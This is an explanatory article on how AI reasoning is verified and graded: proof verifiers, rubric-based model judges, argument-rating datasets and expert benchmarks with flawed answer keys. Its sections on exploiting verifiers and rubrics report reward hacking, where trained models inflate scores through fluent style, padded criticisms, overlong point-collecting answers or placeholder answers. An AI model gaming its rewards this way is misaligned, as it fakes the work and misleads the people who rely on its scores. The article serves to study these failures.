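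Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so that each proof should lose particular points. Two annotators marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested matched this level of agreement. This result is less favourable to models than that from the Open Proof Corpus, probably because an exact grade is harder to predict than a yes-or-no verdict and because the researchers deliberately made the errors subtle.

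### DeepSeekMath-V2

A verifier can give the right grade for the wrong reason. For example, it could mark the stone derivation wrong because of an imaginary error in line 1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to avoid this, then used it to train a model that writes proofs.

Mathematical experts marked a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and then give a score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's mark.

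This reward doesn't depend on whether the listed problems exist. The experts therefore also marked the quality of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those marks. The verifier's new reward was

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required form, R_score is the earlier reward and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the criticisms. A correct grade with a wholly invented criticism now earns nothing. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier also supplied these quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier rates highly.

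The proof-writing model writes a proof and then grades it. If both parts have the required form, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z measures how accurate the model's assessment of its own proof is, and combines the match between the two grades with the meta-verifier's score. For a proof that the verifier grades 0, a model that claims full marks gets nothing, while one that describes the errors accurately gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore gains something by admitting an error and much more by fixing it.

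As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot the remaining errors, so the researchers began to label new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem. Each proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed criticisms supported, or 1 if no criticism was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced expert marks entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but an error that the verifier consistently misses would end up in its own training data.

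The competition results are independent evidence because human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It started each problem with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores reflect a lot of computation as well as the training on marks.

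### Tests of finding the first wrong step

Researchers test step verifiers by having them identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The usual score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on correct solutions. A verifier that accepts every solution is right on all the correct ones but scores 0 because it is wrong on all the flawed ones.

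*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians, most of them with graduate training, marked 1,860 steps, and reviewers checked the marks three times. The work took more than 500 hours, or over 2.5 hours per solution. A step got no credit if it lacked support or relied on an earlier error.

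GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised step verifier, scored 37.3, although it had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older and mostly easier test. Weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's scores for marking all the steps imply that it recognised about 98% of the correct ones but only 14% of the wrong ones.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains marks on science solutions by various models, including 392 in physics and 391 in chemistry. Three annotators with a degree in the subject looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, they had two rounds in which to read each other's reasons and change their marks. In the final dataset, all three agreed on 87.2% of the physics solutions and 82.4% of the chemistry solutions. Their initial agreement must have been lower, and the researchers discarded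 about 15% of all solutions, including those on which no two annotators agreed.

The marks served only to test verifiers, not to train them. The mathematics scores in the table come from ProcessBench.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 with long reasoning | 80.1 | 67.2 | 52.1 |
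| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 48.7 | 40.8 |
| VersaPRM, 8 billion parameters | 51.5 | 31.0 | 22.4 |

Every verifier did worse in science than in mathematics. The Qwen verifier, which was trained only on mathematics, came close to the best general models in that subject but fell well behind them in physics and chemistry. VersaPRM, which was trained on a wider range of subjects, scored higher than the Qwen verifier in biology (44.3 to 33.6) but not in physics or chemistry, although it is also a much smaller model.

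The two types of verifier also made different mistakes. On flawed solutions, the four best step verifiers missed the first wrong step 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The general models more often marked a correct step before the error as wrong, and GPT-5.5 without long reasoning did so in 42% of flawed solutions. In training, these false alarms would penalise correct steps.

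Olympiad examiners often give partial credit for steps that follow correctly from an earlier error, such as line 3 of the stone derivation. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports marks of this kind on longer derivations. Two olympiad gold medallists in each subject used the official marking schemes to grade five models' answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry olympiads. Each pair graded jointly, so the agreement between graders can't be measured. Two Gemini models also graded the answers, using the official solutions and marking schemes. Their totals were within one point of the medallists' for all five models, out of 30 points in physics and 60 in chemistry. The researchers had adjusted this grading system using the same answers, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

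### Omissions

If the model leaves out line 2 of the stone derivation and goes straight from 2 seconds to 40 metres, the false average speed no longer appears, and a reader has to work out what the missing step assumed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest type of error for both people and models to detect. Unlike an omission, a contradiction or an invented fact gives the reader something specific to object to. Prompts that told models to look for omissions also produced more false alarms.

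In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges passed between 78% and 99% of solutions from which the researchers had deleted a required calculation. These rates somewhat overstate the problem, because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present, and passing a solution is reasonable if a reader can easily fill the gap. In a hard proof, however, the missing step may be the main difficulty.

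### Exploiting the verifier

A verifier's mistakes matter more when a model trains against it. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models on AIME problems, using step verifiers to supply the reward. The reward rose above 0.9, close to the maximum, while accuracy stayed below 4%. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style and conclude that the verifiers mainly detect fluent writing. Lightman and colleagues' verifier remained useful when choosing from more than a thousand solutions, but the model that wrote those solutions was not trained against the verifier, so it could not learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

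Verifiers can also exploit their own rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a judge that was rewarded for each of a human's criticisms it also made. It learned to write far too many criticisms, since some were bound to match. The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised unmatched criticisms, but after long training the judge kept repeating the same criticism.

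### Corrected errors and disagreements between experts

Marking only up to the first error works well for a finished solution but less well for a long reasoning trace, where a model may make a mistake and then correct it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depended on each other in 1,260 traces in mathematics, science and argumentation. In reasoning models, most of the wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer. If a model wrote the stone derivation, then noticed that the average speed is 10 and started again, a verifier that rejected the trace at line 2 would discourage useful self-correction. Marking only the steps that the answer depends on makes more sense for such traces.

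Experts disagree more as the mathematics gets harder. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several graders independently marked models' answers to 18 research-level questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. In some cases, the second grader rejected a proof because they had not heard of a theorem it cited. A verifier trained on such a mark would learn to reject a valid argument, and more graders would help only if at least one of them knew the theorem.

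## Expert rubrics applied by model judges

Many scientific questions have no single answer that a program could check for. For example, good answers to "Why does salt melt ice on a road, and when does it stop working?" vary in length and wording. Researchers score such answers with rubrics. The model judge that applies them is usually an ordinary language model given the criteria in its prompt, whereas a proof verifier is trained on experts' marks.

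### From criteria to a score

A rubric for the salt question could have five criteria. The last column shows a judge's verdicts on one answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that salt lowers the freezing point of water | 5 | Yes |
| Explains that dissolved salt slows refreezing, so melting outpaces it | 4 | No |
| States that table salt stops working below about −21 °C | 3 | Yes |
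| Mentions that the salt needs some liquid water to dissolve in | 2 | Yes |
| Claims that salt melts ice by releasing heat | −3 | Yes |

The last criterion describes an error, because table salt absorbs a little heat as it dissolves. In the version of the formula that Xu and Zhang use, the score is

$$r=\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and v_j is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The answer in the table scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 3)/14, or 0.50. Without the false claim, it would score 10/14, or 0.71. An answer with only the false claim would score −3/14, which the "clip" function raises to 0.

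*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases such criteria positively, as in "avoids claiming that salt releases heat", and gives points for meeting them. The total in the example is then 17, and a blank answer scores 3/17, or 0.18, because it contains no errors.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics as the reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI models turned the reference answers to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions into rubrics, with 7.5 criteria each on average. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

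"Rubrics as Rewards" tested two ways of getting a score from a rubric. In one, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a program added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. This second method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over a judge that gave such ratings without a rubric. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise".

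### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare criteria written by physicians directly with criteria written by models. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
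| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models that had a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Rubrics they wrote without one were hardly better than showing the judge the reference answer. Much of the value therefore came from the knowledge in the reference answer, regardless of who turned it into a rubric. A stronger model can partly make up for a missing reference, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without one gave 34.2% in a similar experiment.

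Models seem to be worse at writing criteria that deduct points. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting an answer's likely errors takes human experience. A chemistry teacher, for instance, may have read the claim about heat in dozens of exam scripts.

Expert rubrics take a lot of work. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals wrote 80 tasks from their own fields, with about 15 to 60 criteria for each, without help from language models. They then marked three responses to each task. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. Experts also wrote the rubrics for OpenAI's FrontierScience test. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a compromise in which Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts the criteria, an expert rewrites them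 and at least one other expert reviews the result.

### Half a million rubrics for science questions

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 write the rubrics for a collection of 545,000 questions. They used a model because expert rubrics, even at ten hours each, would have taken more than five million hours.

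Dr. SCI is a collection of questions drawn from four public datasets, one of them Gunjal and colleagues' science questions. Malformed answers, duplicates and questions that overlapped with the evaluation tests were removed. Qwen3-32B then tried each question eight times to estimate its difficulty, and the 413,000 questions it always got right were dropped. The final collection has 461,000 questions with checkable answers and 545,000 open-ended ones. It contains no open-ended mathematics, because those questions mostly required proofs and led to overlong responses.

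Each open-ended question has 14.5 criteria on average, of four types. "Essential" criteria, which an answer must meet to be valid, have a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which describe serious common mistakes, 0.9. The judge also compares the final answer with the reference answer, with a weight of 4.0. The judge is Qwen3-4B, which is no larger than the model in training and gives its verdicts without a long reasoning trace. A large judge would require a lot of compute, since one training step with 1,024 open-ended questions and eight attempts at each requires about 127,000 verdicts.

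Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on a million responses from other models. They then used reinforcement learning on both kinds of question, starting with fairly easy ones and adding harder ones to replace those the model had mastered. GPQA-general in the table contains the GPQA-Diamond questions without the answer options.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.7% | 5.6% |
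| After fine-tuning | 59.2% | 26.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.2% | 32.4% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 60.0% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating other models, and the later gains also reflect training on checkable answers. A smaller experiment separated the effects of different rewards:

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.5% | 16.3% |
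| Answer check | 100,000 checkable | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Judge's single verdict | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Rubric only | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric and final answer | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8% | 23.6% |
| Both kinds of question | 100,000 checkable, 53,000 open-ended | 54.2% | 24.9% |

Rubrics helped most on questions without answer options, and combining them with answer checks gave the best results. The figures for GPQA-general are less certain, because the paper elsewhere reports 24.6% for what appears to be the same starting model. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a two-point difference is about four questions.

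Rubrics can also improve training on problems with checkable answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Yuan and colleagues used rubrics to penalise unjustified steps in mathematical solutions that an answer check would accept.

### Answers that collect points

When Chen and colleagues used rubrics alone, the model learned to write long answers that met many criteria without solving the problem. Within 100 training steps, the average response grew to more than 8,192 tokens, compared with about 6,300 in training with answer checks. The salt rubric has the same weakness. An answer that lists many possible explanations, including the false one about heat, could meet all five criteria and score 11/14, or 0.79. A shorter answer with no errors that leaves out the slower refreezing scores 0.71.

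Chen and colleagues also report that most scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and argue that such small differences give a weak training signal. With a narrow spread, a judge's random mistakes account for more of the difference between answers. The narrow spread doesn't in itself make the updates smaller, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

Their remedy was to weight the final answer heavily, which more than doubled the spread of scores. A response can still collect points without getting that answer right. In a printed example about archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and birds, the 14 criteria have a combined weight of 11, so a response that met them all but got the final answer wrong could still score 11/15, or 0.73. Chen and colleagues mention a stricter option, which generally keeps the score at 0.5 or below unless the final answer is correct.

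Having the judge give a single verdict on the final answer worked worse than using the rubric. In an early experiment, the judge accepted meaningless placeholders such as "$ANSWER", and the model soon wrote almost nothing but these. Instructing the judge to check that the answer was complete and meaningful solved this problem, but the judge still made mistakes on real answers. For example, it passed a response that, by the researchers' reading, named only one of the four conditions in the reference answer.

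*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives no partial credit. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, which makes the score very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes a list of 15 criteria only 46% of the time.

Response length affects rubric scores less when the model has not trained on them. Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to write in more detail, which made its responses 32% longer but raised its ProfBench score by only 1.1 points.

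### How closely judges match experts

ProfBench contains 7,347 response-criterion pairs from 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The responses came from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, and for each pair an expert decided whether the response met the criterion. Two other experts from the same field marked 1,127 of these pairs again. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.912, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If about half of the verdicts were "yes", this would mean two experts agreed on roughly 96% of pairs.

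Wang and colleagues compared more than 40 model judges with the experts on half of the data. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so that a judge can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. For each of the three models that wrote the responses, they also subtracted the experts' rate of "yes" verdicts from the judge's. The bias index is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest.

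| Judge | Macro-F1, all | Physics | Chemistry | Bias index | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 87.3 | 70.2 | 1.0 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed reasoning effort | 78.7 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 0.5 | $0.70 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78.3 | 90.2 | 68.2 | 2.3 | $30.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 0.9 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.9 | 69.8 | 62.9 | 13.8 | $0.56 |

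The best judges agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other, especially in chemistry. The judges were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. An inexpensive open model did about as well as the best commercial one. However, Wang and colleagues used results on the same data to decide when the open model should reason longer, so its scores may be slightly too high.

A judge can have a low bias index and still be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 scored all three models about 5 percentage points too high, so its ranking would still be fair. GPT-4.1-nano was biased against o3, another OpenAI model, although people often worry that judges favour models from their own developer. It marked o3's responses 14.5 points too low, and Grok 4's only 0.7 points too low. More reasoning generally improved agreement with the experts but also increased bias, often in favour of o3.

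Averaging over a whole test partly cancels a model judge's mistakes on individual criteria. The chosen judge's overall scores for the three models were within 1.3 points of the scores based on the experts' marks. Reinforcement learning benefits less from this averaging, because each reward depends on a few verdicts about one answer.

Model judges have particular trouble with criteria that deduct points. Xu and Zhang compared their judge with a stronger model on 578 criterion-answer pairs. The two agreed on 87.0% of all pairs and on 92.8% of those with criteria that add points. But when the judge applied a criterion that deducts points to a clean answer, it wrongly reported an error 39% of the time, often because it treated an omission as an error. In the salt example, one false alarm like this would lower an answer's score by 3/14, or 0.21. Xu and Zhang therefore gave small weights to criteria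 that deduct points.

A judge's verdict may depend little on the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations but left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers written by a Llama model. Another model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not most, since the researchers checked them by hand.

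One remedy is to show the judge examples that experts have already marked, as *Xpertbench* does. Agreement between several model judges is a poor substitute for comparing them with experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

### How the judging calls are run

The same judge and rubric can give different scores depending on how a program makes its calls to the judge. Xu and Zhang found that running many calls at once, with a time limit on each, lowered scores by up to 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because criteria counted as unmet when their calls timed out. Many of the improvements researchers try to measure are much smaller. For example, rubric training had raised the score of Xu and Zhang's smaller model by only 0.027 on a test of open-ended science questions.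 Xu and Zhang rescored every model with one call at a time.

The form of the verdict matters too. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical and science questions using different judging procedures. The two models, two judges and four tests gave 16 comparisons for each procedure.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the trained models |
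|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Explanation after the verdict, not before it or left out | Best in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Better in only 6 of 16 |

Most differences were small. Ratings from 0 to 10 rarely give two answers the same score, which helps because GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose scores are all equal. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on these ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings agreed less with stronger models' verdicts on medical and science answers. The most accurate judging procedure was therefore not always the best one for training. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing the numerical scale changed many judges' scores, though stronger judges were less affected,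 and that stating the maximum score in the prompt helped.

Judging all the criteria in one call saves money, but it made the smaller judge mark criteria as true more often, mainly those near the start and middle of the list. People who mark several qualities at once show a similar bias, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for this reason.

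### Correct answers that the rubric misses

One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. Of its 22 points, it gives 5 for using a particular formula and 3 for showing its result, 780 milliequivalents. A doctor who reached the same safe starting dose by another standard method would lose those 8 points.

When writing a rubric, models can also copy errors from the question. A question about the solubility of boric acid asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric gives 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. An answer that points out the mistake might lose those points, depending on the judge.

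The simplest remedy is to write criteria that describe what an answer must achieve, without prescribing a method. Chen and colleagues did something similar with reference answers when they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond. One question asks for an energy difference large enough to distinguish two short-lived quantum states. Only one of the original options is large enough, but without the options, any value well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is correct. For such questions, they used GPT-4o to extract a condition from the published explanation, and this condition serves as the reference answer.

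Rubric writers can also test a rubric before using it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* measures the share of correct answers that pass and the share of flawed answers that fail. It separately counts the unplanned flaws the rubric catches. A set of correct answers that use different methods would show whether a rubric unfairly favours one method, but someone has to know that the other methods are correct.

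### Disagreements between experts

Experts in ProfBench largely agreed on whether a response met a given criterion. This doesn't show that they would have written the same criteria or given them the same weights, and the reviewers' frequent requests for changes suggest that they often would not have. In the salt rubric, a chemist might consider the mechanism essential, while a road engineer might give more weight to the temperature limit.

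*ProfBench*'s main remedy was to have the criteria reviewed repeatedly until a reviewer approved them. *Xpertbench* went further and removed tasks whose marking depended on subjective preference. Removing them makes scores more consistent, but it also excludes questions on which competent experts disagree, such as those scientists face when they interpret ambiguous results or choose between theories that fit the data equally well.

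### Rating arguments when the conclusion is disputed

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have built a dataset for questions on which experts disagree. They ask experts to rate individual arguments, because people can often agree that an objection is weak even when they disagree about the position it attacks. Cooper, one of the researchers, says that AI systems may have to help with many tasks where there is no practical way to test answers against experience.

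The dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), covers subjects such as decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and AI safety. According to Epoch AI, it now contains 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes an earlier version with 951 rated critiques. The experts rate each critique on seven scales:

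| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How important the attacked point is to the position |
| Strength | How successfully the critique attacks that point |
| Correctness | Whether its claims are true |
| Clarity | How unambiguous it is after careful reading |
| Dead weight | How much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position |
| Single issue | How far it concentrates on one point |
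| Overall | Its quality as a whole |

Suppose someone argues that fish can't suffer because only beings with language can. The objection that human babies suffer without having language strongly attacks the central premise. A critique that corrects the spelling of a fish's Latin name is completely correct but has almost no centrality.

To score a model as a judge, researchers compare its ratings, from 0 to 1, with an expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula:

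$$\begin{aligned}L={}&0.5\,|\Delta\text{overall}|+0.2\,|\Delta(\text{centrality}\times\text{strength})|+0.1\,|\Delta\text{clarity}|\\&+0.1\,|\Delta\text{correctness}|+0.05\,|\Delta\text{dead weight}|+0.05\,|\Delta\text{single issue}|\end{aligned}$$

Each Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's. For the objection about babies, an expert might give 0.9 for centrality, 0.8 for strength and 0.7 overall. If a model gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 and matches the expert's other ratings, its loss is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.15. If the expert rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, with equal weight.

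Epoch AI instead reports the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts'. This measures whether the model orders arguments as the experts do, but it doesn't detect ratings that are consistently too high or too low. A model that rated every argument 0.2 higher than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation.

The ratings depend heavily on a few people. Cooper gave most of the ratings in the first version, and several colleagues rated some of the same critiques as a check. Four of them rated a common set of 50 and then discussed their disagreements for about eight hours. The dataset records the ratings from before and after such discussions, so users can see how much the experts changed them. In the current version, at least 782 of the 1,461 arguments have only one rating, because there are only 679 more ratings than arguments.

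The ratings can support a claim that a model judges arguments much as these experts do. They can't show that a position is true, since a true position may be poorly defended and a false one may attract only weak objections. The researchers use other tests for questions with definite answers. Anthropic describes a companion set of 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, nearly all original, which a second expert checked. Another 130 questions measure which approach to decision theory a model favours, and the researchers keep these separate from the ability questions.

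Longer reasoning did not usually improve models' ratings in the July 2026 paper. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that fine-tuning a model on the experts' ratings did bring its ratings of new critiques closer to theirs. The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so the judge was not relying only on style. Most of the improvement came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models, so there is less evidence that the trained judge can choose between two good arguments.

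## Tests of scientific reasoning written by experts

Tests for comparing models also rely on experts' reference answers and rubrics. An influential early test was GPQA, the source of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions to be hard to answer even with a search engine. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Once the leading models all score that high, a test can no longer show which is better, so researchers have to write a harder one.

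### How OpenAI made FrontierScience

FrontierScience covers physics, chemistry and biology in two parts. For the Olympiad part, 42 medalists or national team coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer problems. For the Research part, 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote open-ended problems. Each Research problem should resemble one step in a real research project and take at least three to five hours to solve.

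In one Olympiad problem, two heavy bodies orbit each other at a distance R, and the model has to find a point where a small third body would keep its place relative to them. The reference answer is a position on the line through the two bodies, −R(1 + 5α/12), where α is one body's share of their total mass. A program can check a formula like this. In a Research problem about phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped molecules, the model has to explain how replacing certain nitrogen atoms changes the molecules' properties. Under one rubric criterion, an answer earns a full point for explaining why traditional synthesis offers little control over those positions, or half a point for only mentioning that traditional methods have limits.

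The team tried the draft problems on OpenAI's internal models. If a model solved an Olympiad problem, the writer had to change it. The team discarded or heavily revised any Research problem on which a model scored highly. At least one other expert reviewed each Olympiad problem and at least two reviewed each Research problem, and a problem stayed in only if its writer and reviewers agreed on it. Experts then chose 100 Olympiad problems and 60 Research problems to publish, from more than 500 Olympiad and 200 Research problems, and OpenAI keeps the rest private.

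Wang and colleagues expect this procedure to put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. For example, if two equally good models each independently solve half of the drafts, and the team removes every draft that the first model solves, that model scores 0% on the remaining drafts while the second still scores 50%. The real effect is smaller, because newer models can solve some problems that the models used for selection could not.

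### The first scores

A Research answer passes if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points in its rubric. GPT-5 applied the rubrics, so its grading errors affect the Research scores. GPT-5.2 solved 77% of the Olympiad problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 76%. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 both passed 25% of the Research problems.

These differences are too small to rank the models. With 100 problems, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, due to chance in which problems were chosen. With 60 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of about 11 points.

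Scoring each problem as pass or fail also discards information about partial credit. A model that earned 6.5 points on every Research problem would score 0%, while one that earned 10 points on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest would score 25%. The first model might be more useful to a scientist who can fill gaps in an answer.

All these models date from 2025, so their scores show how hard the test was at the start but are weak evidence of how current models would do. Even a perfect score would leave much of research untested, because the test's writers have already chosen the question and described the system, and the model doesn't collect data or find out later that its answer was wrong.

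### How selecting hard questions concentrates wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Removing the questions that models get right therefore removes many sound questions and few faulty ones. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models match 80% of the correct keys but only 5% of the wrong ones. If the organisers remove every question where a model matched the key, 190 questions with correct keys and about 48 with wrong keys remain, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 20%.

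| Stage | Sound keys | Wrong keys | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Removed | 760 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| After selection | 190 | 47.5 | 20% |

About 238 questions remain, and a fifth of them have wrong answer keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 80%. The faulty share grows as models improve. If models matched 95% of the correct keys, only about 48 questions with correct keys would remain, and half of the final test would be faulty.

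Thorough review after the selection can fix this. In the first example, reviewers who found 80% of the remaining wrong keys would bring the share of wrong keys back down to about 5%. To do that, they would have to work out many of the answers themselves, which is slow when the questions are hard. A reviewer who only checks that the writer's explanation is plausible will miss many errors.

### Humanity's Last Exam

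Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which range from mathematics to ancient languages. Examples include translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and stating how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird (University of Sydney, 2026). The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers did not require a full check of its accuracy.

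In 2025, FutureHouse, the organisation behind ether0, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one reads the question or the evidence.

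The post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's exact figure of 29%, with a margin of 3.7 points, and its view that the incentives for question writers caused the errors. Scale AI then did its own check of a similar set of questions and found an error rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when experts' disagreements were counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's.

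A conflict with the literature doesn't always make a key wrong. In one dispute from the audit, one side held that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, while the *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people introduced snakeflies there but they did not become established. Both may be right, depending on what the question asks. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its search agent can find such conflicts. But even Scale AI's lower figure means nearly one in five of these keys was doubtful.

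*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full test. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The early score was low partly because the organisers had removed every question that models of the time could answer, and the later score benefited from tools, which help with questions about obscure facts.

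Wrong answer keys make it hard to tell how much models' scores can still improve. If 18% of all the answer keys were wrong and Claude Fable 5.2 matched none of them, they would account for about two-thirds of the 26% of questions it missed. The share of wrong keys may be lower than 18%, since the audits covered only certain subjects and keys in mathematics may be easier to check.

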